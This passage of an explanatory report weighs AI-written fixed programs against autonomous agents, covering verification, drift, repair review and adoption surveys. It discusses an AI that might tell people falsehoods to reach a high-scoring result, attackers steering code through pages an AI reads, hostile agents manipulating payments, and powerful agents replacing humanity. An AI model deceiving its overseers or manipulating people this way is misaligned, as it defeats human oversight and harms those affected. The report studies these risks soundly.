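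Serbanuta and colleagues got much better results when software and AI translated specifications that experts had already reviewed. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations, and AI reviewers found no errors in the others they checked. But those translations started from exact statements, which someone who asks an AI to tidy up a folder doesn't supply. For a request like that, a reviewer could imagine the worst program that would still satisfy the specification, such as one that deletes everything, and add conditions until that program fails.

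### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using proofs to limit the harm that AI systems can do in the world. The approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

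For the steel mill, the world model would describe how hot steel responds to the rollers, and the specification would limit the force and torque. The verifier would have to prove that the controller never exceeds those limits. Siboni and colleagues did not prove this, since their three properties concern only the controller's requests.

The main objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this is especially true of the most serious threats from AI. To prove that an AI's actions won't harm people's health, for example, researchers would need a detailed model of human biology and accurate measurements of the body's starting state.

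Missing information can be a problem even when only software is involved. In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) describe a program that makes a transfer after an outside component has checked the request's digital signature. The component may work perfectly, but the signature it checks may not cover the amount or the recipient. Because the component's code isn't available, someone has to read its documentation and any security warnings to find out. Mitchell and Wang suggest having an AI collect this evidence and grade its strength. This would produce a well-organised judgement rather than a proof, and they haven't tested the idea.

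Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious instead of complete. If engineers don't know exactly how hard the steel will be, they can prove that the controller is safe for every hardness within a wide range. The proof can also put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they diverge.

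These are good answers for systems that engineers understand well, but the guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters is δ. The total probability of harm is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the limit is about one in a hundred, and a stronger proof would barely change it. To lower δ, people have to test the model against the world.

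For programs that handle files or payments, the world model may need little more than a contract for each function, and developers can test those contracts thoroughly. A steel mill needs a model of hot metal, and engineers can measure and improve its accuracy. But for an AI that advises a government on its economy, nobody can currently write a model that would make δ small, or a specification that everyone affected would accept.

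## What happens when conditions change after the program is deployed?

Tests and proofs cover the conditions that someone anticipated when the program was written. After deployment, websites change their layouts, companies change their policies, and AI providers replace their models. A fixed program keeps applying its original rules, whereas an AI agent that acts directly may notice the change and try something else. AI can often repair a broken program, but someone has to check the program again after each repair.

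### Carrying on or improvising

Suppose a shop starts listing its prices without sales tax. The headphones program still accepts any price below $200, so it may choose a $198 pair that costs $214 at checkout. An agent that acts directly might notice the words "plus tax" and pick a cheaper pair, or it might decide that $214 is close enough, and nobody can tell in advance which it will do.

Letting an AI improvise can work well. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports that an agent loop recovered from 67% of the errors that would have stopped a fixed script.

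But agents also struggle when a website changes. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested agents that had learned reusable skills on three kinds of website, keeping the 355 tasks the same but changing the sites. Average success fell from 41% to 35% when the pages were rearranged, and to 19% when pop-ups blocked the agents' clicks, although every task was still possible. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so current ones would probably cope better.

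When nothing changes, a fixed program has the advantage of doing the same thing every time. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, had a script and an agent download the same 71 breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website, twice, a week apart. The script got all 71 both times. The agent missed five in the first week and none in the second. It also took 207 seconds per patient, compared with 16 for the script. The agent used a cheap 2025 model, and the website's layout stayed the same, so the study doesn't show which approach would have handled a redesign better.

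The script also made five wrong downloads, because it sometimes picked the wrong part of the page or a part that was still loading. It didn't crash when this happened. Silent failures like these are the most worrying for a fixed program, because nobody repairs a program that seems to work. According to *UFO2* (2025), even a reordered button or a renamed menu can silently break an automation script. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) describes scripts that end up on the wrong page and still report success.

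### What happens when a program sees less?

Zhang and colleagues tested how AI-written programs perform when they can observe less. In four maze games, the researchers reduced the area the programs could see from 7 by 7 squares to 5 by 5. In three StarCraft battles, they reduced how far each unit could see from 9 map units to 5. They then let the AI revise each program once. The AI could read the game's source code but couldn't try out the revised program.

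| Task | Normal view | Reduced view | Reduced view, after one revision |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Maze with a key and a locked door | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Maze with four rooms | 100% | 1% | 98.7% |
| Maze with moving obstacles | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Maze that requires remembering a clue | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 100% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Eight soldiers against nine | 85.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
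| Three Stalkers and five Zealots against three and six | 100% | 5.7% | 34.0% |

The maze programs failed mainly because the format of their input had changed. Suppose a program receives the visible squares as one list, row by row. In a view seven squares wide, the eighth entry is the first square of the second row. In a view five squares wide, it is the third square of that row, so the program looks for a wall in the wrong place. Showing the programs the whole maze gave them more information but was almost as harmful, with success rates between 0% and 11%. One revision brought all four back to 100%.

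In StarCraft, the shorter sight didn't change the format. All three programs still ran, and the one for three Stalkers against five Zealots won almost as often as before. The other two rarely won, because their rules depended on information about nearby units that was no longer available. Neural networks with the same short sight won the battle of eight against nine 95% of the time, so it was still winnable. But it seems to have needed different tactics, which the AI didn't find in one attempt without practice.

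A revision can also damage a program that works. When the researchers increased the units' sight range to 15, the original program for eight units against nine still won 98% of its battles. The AI revised it anyway, and the new version won 71%. Anyone who accepts a revision should first check that it does better than the program it replaces.

### A changed format or a changed problem

A repair is much easier to check if only the format has changed, because the old program's decisions are still right. Let *f*(*s*) be the old description of a situation *s*, and *f*′(*s*) the new one. If π is the old program, the new program π′ should satisfy

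π′(*f*′(*s*)) = π(*f*(*s*)) for every *s*

A developer can check a repaired program by writing recorded situations in both the old and new data formats, then looking for any case where the original and repaired programs choose different actions. For example, if a shop renames `price` to `unit_price`, the repaired program should pick the same headphones as the original did.

This check doesn't work when the problem has changed, because the old decisions may now be wrong. After the shop removes tax from its listed prices, a program that makes the same choices as before repeats the old mistake. Someone has to decide on a new rule, then test and review it as if the program were new.

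A program that has been revised to run in new conditions may still perform badly. Zhang and colleagues took the program written for eight soldiers against nine and tried it in battles of other sizes. It couldn't run because the length of each unit's list of observations had changed. After one revision, it ran in all three new battles. It won 94% of the time with ten against eleven, but only 14% with five against six, and it never won with 27 against 30.

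### How often do programs break, and who repairs them?

Companies have long used fixed scripts to click through office software, a practice called robotic process automation, and complained about the upkeep. IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* covers a 2022 survey in which 84% of respondents in finance and 80% in healthcare reported broken scripts at least once a week. Of all respondents, 41% said a repair took more than five hours. The survey was conducted for Robocorp, an automation company with an interest in showing that existing scripts break.

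More recent evidence suggests that AI can take over most of this work. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an AI write Python programs that fetch answers from live websites, such as whether a Beijing theatre has a performance tomorrow. About 5% of the programs needed repair during an evaluation that ran mainly over six days in January 2026. A repair agent looked at each changed page, rewrote the code and got all of them running again. People spent about three minutes on each program, mostly on the final check, compared with an estimated four hours to design and maintain one by hand.

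If 5% of programs broke every six days, only about 4% would last a year without a repair (0.95⁶¹). The real share is probably higher, because some websites rarely change while others break the same programs repeatedly. But the repair agent acted only when a program crashed, returned nothing or gave an obviously invalid answer, so it might have missed a program that returned last year's performance dates.

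Many breakages come from changes in format. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that recorded web scripts mostly break because buttons and other elements move or get new labels, and less often because the website has dropped a feature. This helps explain why the repairs went so well.

Developers can also reduce repairs by keeping the details of a website in shared functions. In the design by Chow and colleagues, `search_products` can use either the shop's programming interface or its visible search page, and it returns the same kind of list either way. If the shop redesigns the page, developers rewrite that function and don't have to change the programs that call it. A mistake in the function would affect all those programs, so it deserves a more careful review than any single program.

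### When the model behind a program changes

A program with bounded model calls can start to behave differently even if nobody has edited it. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers sometimes update their models without announcing what changed, and retire versions 12 to 18 months after release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that such an update may require a new assessment of a regulated product, such as medical software, even if the product's own code is the same.

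In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared how several of Anthropic's models handled the same coding requests. Some added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, one wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change by the provider may be responsible, but model outputs also vary by chance, and a single failure isn't enough to show which was the cause.

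Checking the form of an answer catches most format changes but not changes in the model's judgement. In the health insurance example, one version of the model might count a drug that the patient stopped taking because of side effects as a failed treatment, and the next version might not. Both versions return a valid yes or no, so the check passes, but the insurer starts denying treatment to patients it would have approved a month earlier. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this kind of drift over long use.

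*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of it:

*D* = Pr[*g_t*(*x*) ≠ *g*_(*t*+1)(*x*)]

Here *g_t*(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* of the system chooses for request *x*, such as approving it or sending it to a person. *D* is the share of requests that the new version decides differently. If an insurer runs 200 old charts through both versions and six decisions change, *D* is 3%. Someone can then read those six charts and judge which version was right in each case.

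Finding no changed decisions in the sample would be reassuring but not conclusive. If the update had changed 1.5% of all decisions, a random sample of 200 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰). For an insurer that decides 10,000 cases a month, 150 decisions a month would then change without the insurer knowing. The insurer also has to make the comparison, or at least save the old model's answers, before the provider retires that model.

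### What should a program do when something goes wrong?

A programmer can prepare for trouble by having the program stop, hand the case to a person, switch to a safe default or ask the AI for a new version. The best choice depends on whether a wrong action can be undone and what happens if nobody acts.

Stopping is usually right for payments. A supplier who gets paid a day late loses little, while money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so an agent that finds another way to make the payment could do more harm than a program that stops. Baya's programs report the error and exit without giving an answer. They also have to distinguish a failure from an empty result. "No unpaid invoices" is a valid answer, but a program shouldn't report it if it couldn't log in to check.

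Stopping a program halfway can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose a program replaces a customer's order by cancelling the old one and creating a new one. If it stops between the two steps, the customer has no order. If it stops just after creating the new order and someone runs it again, the customer may get two. Chow and colleagues' contracts specify whether each function only reads data or also changes something, so a programmer can see where a restart would be risky.

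Handing over to a person works well when the cases are independent and can wait. Schulz and colleagues' script, for example, logs any report it can't download and moves on to the next one, and someone deals with the log later. Handing over works badly when the person has little time to respond. If software hands control to the driver while a car is merging onto a highway, the driver may have only a second or two to understand the situation.

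Some systems can't stop safely. A patient with diabetes still needs insulin when the program that sets the dose gets a reading it can't interpret. The steel-mill controller that kept requesting the same impossible reduction was harmless only because it ran in a simulator. A real slab would have kept cooling. These systems need a safe default, such as a preset insulin dose and an alarm. The default must not depend on the part that failed. If a glucose sensor breaks, a dose based on its last reading may be no safer than the dose the program would have set.

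Improvising is most valuable when waiting is harmful and nobody has prepared a default. *SHIELDA* (2025) points out that traditional error handling assumes a programmer can predict what will go wrong. An agent might work out that a hospital's delivery is stuck because a road has flooded, and order the supplies from somewhere else. A fixed program can do this only if someone planned for it.

Asking the AI for a new version keeps some of that flexibility, but the repair can still fail, and someone has to spend time reviewing the result. The information the AI needs to make the repair may also give an attacker a way to influence the code, as with Baya's error messages.

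### How many revisions can people check?

Suppose reviewing a revision takes *r* hours, the AI makes *n* revisions a month, and reviewers have *H* hours a month. The share of revisions that they can review is

min(1, *H* / (*nr*))

For one full-time reviewer with 160 hours a month, who spends two hours on each revision, this gives:

| Time between revisions | Revisions in 30 days | Hours of review needed | Share that one person can review |
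| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| A month | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| A day | 30 | 60 | 100% |
| An hour | 720 | 1,440 | 11% |
| A minute | 43,200 | 86,400 | 0.2% |

A company could hire nine reviewers to keep up with hourly revisions, but it would need 540 if the AI revised the program every minute. Even 540 reviewers couldn't help much, because the AI would have written about 120 newer versions by the time anyone finished reading one. If the program also takes about one action a minute, the AI is choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, so it is again an acting agent, although it writes its choices as code.

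The repair workload depends as much on the number of programs as on how often each one changes. If a company had 1,000 programs that broke as often as Zhou and colleagues' programs did, it would need about 250 repairs a month. If each repair took two hours, the work would occupy three full-time reviewers, even though a typical program would go months without a change.

If the AI rewrites only the step that failed, as *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* recommends, a reviewer might need ten minutes per repair instead of two hours. Reviewing the 250 repairs would then take about 42 hours.

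Frequent revisions also give an attacker more chances to influence the code, especially if the AI reads the latest web pages before each one.

Automated checks can keep up with revisions much better than human reviewers can. The audit of the steel-mill controllers was quick enough to repeat for every version, even if the AI wrote one each minute. A developer could use such checks to decide which revisions need human review. A repair that only changes how the program reads a web page might go live after automatic tests, while one that adds a new kind of action or raises a spending limit would wait for a reviewer.

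## Would developers and users choose tools over agents?

Building, checking and repairing a program takes work that people can skip by letting an AI act directly, so the strategy helps only if developers and users have good reasons to choose it. Many companies already restrict their AI agents heavily, and fixed programs suit much of their repeated work. But people have more reason to use agents for one-off jobs, vague requests and research, and the companies with the most powerful AI rely heavily on agents themselves.

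### Advice or action

People were arguing about this long before AI could write useful programs. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critical review of a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent start with the same calculation and differ only in the last step:

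```
best = max(actions, key=lambda a: score(a, data))

report(best)     # a tool ends with this line
execute(best)    # an agent ends with this one
```

Karnofsky thought that programmers could almost always separate choosing an action from carrying it out, and leave out the instruction to act. He thought a tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because it isn't trying to achieve anything in the world.

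Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied that the reporting step is much harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. Developers could ask for plans that people understand, but they would have to define "understand" precisely enough for a machine. An AI that chooses explanations based on the results they produce might tell people something false if their believing it would lead to the highest-scoring result.

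Yudkowsky also denied that most software only gives advice. A car applies stability control without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds.

Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a fixed program such as stability control acts without asking, but engineers chose and tested its rules before anyone drove the car. The headphones program also acts by itself, adding a pair to the cart, so Karnofsky would have called it an agent. People check its rules once instead of judging each recommendation. Yudkowsky's objection then applies to the code. If nobody can understand a program or prove anything about it, people have to trust it as they would the unexplained DNA sequence.

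Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports the case for building programs. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They invented a new method and ran it on computers, because nobody can find such solutions by thought alone. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to do better would also have to write its own code.

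### The pressure to become an agent

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people from tools to agents. The economic argument is that a person who approves every action slows the whole process. If approval takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In a trading system where a person causes half the delay, even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed.

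People may also come to add more mistakes than they catch. In "advanced chess", where people team up with chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves at first. From about 2007, more and more victories came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen's other main argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but it needed to play against itself to become superhuman. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can always give advice and stop. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

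The argument about speed is weak against programs written by AI, because nobody has to approve their actions while they run. In the Atari games, the acting agent was slower than the program. People still cause delays between versions, which matters for a program that needs constant revision.

The argument about learning is a good reason to let an AI act during the build stage. Merler and colleagues' robot programs, for example, improved greatly when the AI could run its own experiments in a simulator. But agents have a real advantage in the run stage, because a fixed program can't learn from something that first happens then, such as a shop's new way of listing prices, until someone starts another build stage.

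An agent could also write a program and run it whenever that was the best option, so an agent that always chose well would never do worse than a fixed program. But a reviewer wants to know that the system can't do anything except run the program, and the reviewer can't know that if the agent is free to abandon it.

Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

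### Many narrow services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people want particular things from AI, such as a translation, a spacecraft design or care for a patient. Separate systems can provide these, and other systems can develop new services as people need them. Drexler therefore saw little practical value in a single self-improving agent that pursues broad goals.

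He addresses the problem of speed by dividing decisions into tactical and strategic ones. Tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, need fast reactions, so competition favours direct control by AI. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options to a person.

Drexler's example of an engineering service resembles a build stage. The system discusses with the client what they want, turns it into a formal specification, and generates and simulates designs until one scores well. It saves good designs for reuse. The system needs people to tell it what they want, so human oversight is not a burden.

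However, Drexler's services don't have to be readable. He accepts that neural networks may stay opaque, and would control them by limiting their information, resources and tasks. He also sees "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and thinks people will probably build general agents "unless actively prevented".

Companies mostly give AI narrow jobs, as Drexler expected. But they often use the same few general models for these jobs, so turning a narrow service into a broad agent may take little more than new instructions and wider permissions.

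### What companies have deployed

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in use or on trial. The first row below comes from the interviews and the others from the survey.

| Finding | Result |
| :- | -: |
| Systems that follow a workflow set in advance | 16 of 20 |
| Systems that take at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% |
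| Systems that depend on people to check their output | 74% |
| Systems that may take minutes or longer to respond | 66% |
| Practitioners who preferred an agent after evaluating an alternative | 83% |

These teams gave up flexibility for more control, but unlike a fixed program, a workflow set in advance can leave decisions to an agent. One system that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. An agent decides how to carry out each step, so someone reading the workflow can't list the agent's actions beforehand. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore without a set workflow, and it did so in a sandbox.

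The 83% figure is some evidence that agents often beat the alternatives, but it comes from people who had already chosen to build agents. Only 39% had compared their agent with an alternative, and the alternatives included human workers as well as ordinary software. The figure isn't evidence that agents would beat a good program written by AI.

Speed and low running costs are two of the clearest advantages of fixed programs, but they mattered less than one might expect. Most of the systems could take minutes to respond, and the interviewed teams considered the cost of running a powerful model negligible compared with the pay of the experts it helped. Their biggest problem was reliability. Some kept old models running because switching to a newer one could break their agents, a problem that programs without model calls don't have.

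Agents have become more common since then, at least in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding agents. Many organisations therefore already use AI to build tools. They may be doing it to save money, though, and a company can build software this way without reading any of the code.

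*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which humans verified 69% of agents' decisions. If many of those decisions follow the same rule, a company could avoid much of that checking by putting the rule in a program and reviewing it once.

Companies may be less willing than they were to let AI agents work without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said they let agents change live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered. If the fall is real, it also affects programs written by AI, because a company that doesn't trust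 automated checks will need people to review each program.

### Rules, audits and the cost of review

Regulated companies have a stronger reason to prefer fixed programs, because they often have to show how a system behaves before they can use it. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*. One company in a safety-regulated field had built an experimental system of agents that split possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. Safety work required documented limits on the system's behaviour, which nobody could provide because its output varied. A person therefore remained responsible for the final evaluation.

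A deterministic program can have documented limits even if an unpredictable AI wrote it. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, similarly distinguishes between a tool and its output. Developers must qualify a tool, or show that it is dependable, if they use it to replace or automate a required step and don't verify its output. In principle, an AI could write aircraft software without being qualified, as long as developers verified the code as thoroughly as the standard requires for human-written code.

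Programs are also easier to audit than agents. Trooskens and colleagues designed their system partly for American healthcare, where regulators may ask how an insurer reached a decision. With a fixed program, an auditor can trace each decision to a specific line of code, but would still need a record of what any model calls returned. The system also builds privacy rules into its templates, so every new program starts with them.

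Programs also make it easier to reproduce an old result, because a company can keep its own copy for as long as it likes. One company that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied needed earlier versions of its AI models to remain available so it could reproduce past results, which becomes a contract issue when an outside vendor supplies the model.

But even where rules make agents hard to use, checking programs can still be slow and difficult. Two of the people interviewed said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing code from scratch was faster than evaluating and debugging an AI's code line by line. Another company avoided AI-written code for its embedded systems (computers built into other devices) because it was too difficult to review and debug. One safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate code.

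Outside regulated fields, few developers put compliance or governance first. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. For most companies, a program's reliability is probably a better selling point than its audit trail.

Reliability over many runs matters little for a one-off job. Someone who wants a birthday present for an aunt who likes gardening might spend longer defining a good present than choosing one. An agent can suggest a few presents, then suggest others if the user says she already has plenty of gloves. The user gets something useful without writing a specification, and would have no reason to keep a program for choosing the present afterwards.

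Better AI could make either agents or tools more attractive. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) distinguishes what an AI can do from what an organisation has enough evidence to delegate to it. Improving the AI can reduce the number of expert evaluations needed before it is safe to use, which would favour agents. But better AI also writes better programs and proofs, which makes programs easier to build and check.

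### When other people pay for the harm

A company may choose an agent even when a program would be better for society as a whole, because the company doesn't pay for all the harm the agent causes. Suppose that each year a program costs *c* more than an agent and prevents expected harm worth *H*, of which the company would have paid a share *s*. The company benefits from the program only if *c* < *sH*, but society benefits if *c* < *H*.

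For example, a program might cost a company $20,000 a year more than an agent and prevent $50,000 a year of expected harm. If the company would pay for only 20% of that harm, the program saves it just $10,000, so it chooses the agent, and society loses $30,000 a year. Making companies liable for more of the harm, or requiring programs for certain jobs, would change that decision. Such a requirement would be easier to justify for software that moves other people's money than for software that chooses birthday presents.

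### If others release powerful agents

The most serious harm might come from a developer who never adopts the strategy. Segerie and Gédéon, who proposed building AI systems through reviewed changes to readable code, concede that a powerful autonomous agent might replace humanity even if people could read all of its code, so their plan relies on an international agreement to confine powerful AIs. They consider such an agreement necessary with or without their plan, but don't think the world is heading toward one.

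AI companies have strong incentives to use agents in their own research, where the next step often depends on the last result. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. A company that wrote and reviewed a program for every experiment could fall behind its rivals, so Branwen's argument about competition is especially strong here.

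Karnofsky argued in 2012 that anyone who releases a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution, and is unlikely to slow down for a theory of how to make agents safe. He favoured security measures to stop such releases. His reasoning also applies to building tools, because a reckless developer is unlikely to wait for someone to review the code.

Partial adoption still reduces the harm from the adopters' own systems, even without an international agreement. If half of the companies in an industry switch to programs, and the programs prevent 80% of the wrong payments and data leaks that their agents would have caused, total harm falls by 40%, assuming all the companies started with the same risk.

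Partial adoption can reduce the risk of a catastrophe that any one developer could cause, but the size of the reduction depends on which developers switch. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous agent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If five of them switch to a strategy that removes their risk completely, that chance falls to about 23%.

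Careful developers are more likely to switch from agents to tools, but they probably posed less risk to begin with. If nine careful developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster and one reckless developer has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 36%. If all nine switch to tools that carry no risk, it falls only to 30%. It could rise if they lose customers to the reckless developer, who then uses the extra money to build a more powerful agent.

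Drexler suggests that advanced AI services could help people defend themselves against dangerous agents, for example by giving strategic advice and running security systems. Fixed programs could help more modestly, by giving hostile agents fewer systems to manipulate. An agent might send thousands of persuasive emails to a company's accounts department. If a fixed program pays only approved suppliers, and only the amounts in signed orders, emails alone cannot make it pay anyone else. The agent would have to find a bug in the program, steal someone's password or persuade a person to change the list of suppliers.
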